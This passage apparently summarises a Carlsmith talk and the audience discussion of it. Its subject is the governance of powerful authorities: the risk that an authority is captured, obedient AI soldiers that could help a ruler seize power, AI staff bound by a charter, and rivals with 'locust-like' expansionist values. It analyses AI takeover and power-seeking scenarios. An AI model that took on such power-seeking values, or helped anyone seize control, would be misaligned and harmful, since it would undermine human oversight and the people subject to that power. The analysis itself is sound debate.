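Even a small risk of capture adds up over time. If an authority had a one in a thousand chance of being captured each year, and nobody could recover it afterwards, the chance of capture would be about 10% within a century and 63% within a thousand years.

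Cheap enforcement can also make an authority less fair. Ostrom considers a coalition that is large enough to impose new rules on everyone else. If its members have to enforce the rules themselves, they save money by choosing rules that other people also benefit from and will mostly obey. If outside authorities do the enforcing, the coalition has less reason to consider the others, and the rules are more likely to favour its own members. Very cheap AI police could have the same effect.

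An older protection against tyranny is that human soldiers and officials may refuse to help a ruler seize power. AI could also remove this protection, because AI soldiers that obeyed whoever commanded them wouldn't refuse.

An authority might be safer if its AI staff followed a written charter and refused any order the charter forbids, including orders from their own commanders. But the owners would need a way to check that the systems had this goal, and they would have to decide who could amend the charter. If nobody could, any mistakes in it would be permanent, but a body that could amend it would be an obvious target for a power-seeker.

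### Rivals that cannot be bargained with

Carlsmith's locust-like agents provide the strongest case for a powerful authority. He imagines one arriving in a new galaxy and burning it as fast as possible to reach the next one perhaps 1% faster. An agent that wanted to turn galaxies into paperclips would agree with its rivals to avoid this waste, but a locust-like agent wouldn't. If it also enjoys building weapons, its rivals can't persuade it to end an arms race either.

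It is pointless to show restraint in the hope that such an agent will do the same. Carlsmith compares this to cooperating with a program that always defects. The majority would have to prevent anyone from creating agents with these values, or stop those agents before they grew too powerful. He mentions limits on space colonisation, reproduction, technological progress and military forces as possible ways to do so.

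Carlsmith finds these measures frightening and compares them to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. People who support strong control usually imagine their favourite version of it, but they may get a worse one. A government with these powers could become totalitarian or simply be incompetent. It could also make the world uniform and stagnant, like a guild that keeps out newcomers to protect its members.

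He also doubts that such control is possible. The authority would need great foresight and would have to prevent the same kind of competition among its own members. Agents that come to value power for its own sake may have an advantage over those that want it only as a means to something else, so some pressure towards locust-like values always remains. Inside the authority, for example, officials who cared only about enlarging their departments might win more funding than officials who cared about the public.

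One member of Carlsmith's audience suggested banning only locust-like agents and letting everyone else live as they liked. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if only a narrow range of values had an unfair advantage, but he thought people would first have to check the other ways good values might lose. Another audience member pointed out that the first such agents would probably be only partly like locusts. The authority enforcing the ban would then have to decide how much a company or an AI may care about growth before it counts as dangerous, and it could easily use such a vague rule against its opponents.

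A world taken over by locust-like agents might not be completely worthless, because the agents would still need intelligence to build spaceships and outwit rivals, and Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether any sufficiently intelligent, self-reflective agent would be conscious. But he thinks unrestrained competition could plausibly end very badly, and that this is reason enough not to simply allow it. He expects the best futures to require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least from locust-like agents, despite the risks.

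A commenter on the talk thought much less control might be enough, putting the chance that space warfare favours defenders in most respects at about 80%. If defenders could hold their galaxies with few resources, locust-like agents would take only what nobody was guarding. The commenter estimated that leaving such agents alone would lose about 20% of the future's value on average, but still wanted serious precautions if defence turned out to be hard, or while nobody knew. By that estimate, an authority that removed the danger completely but had more than a 20% chance of ruining the future would be worse than no authority.

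Carlsmith said in the talk that people often tell him they are confident defenders have the advantage in space, and that their confidence surprises him. He isn't an expert on the physics and didn't offer his own estimate.

An advantage for defenders would also make the authority less dangerous to the owners. If each unit used in defence counted as three, the authority would need only 20 units, instead of 60, to win 75% of the time against a power-seeker with 20. The owners would keep 60 units, and if the authority attacked them, they would be the defenders. If they united, they would win 90% of the time, compared with 25% in the table.

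Twenty units are enough for an authority that only guards what the owners already have. An authority that had to enter a power-seeker's territory, search it for forbidden weapons and shut down its factories would be the attacker, and would need far more.
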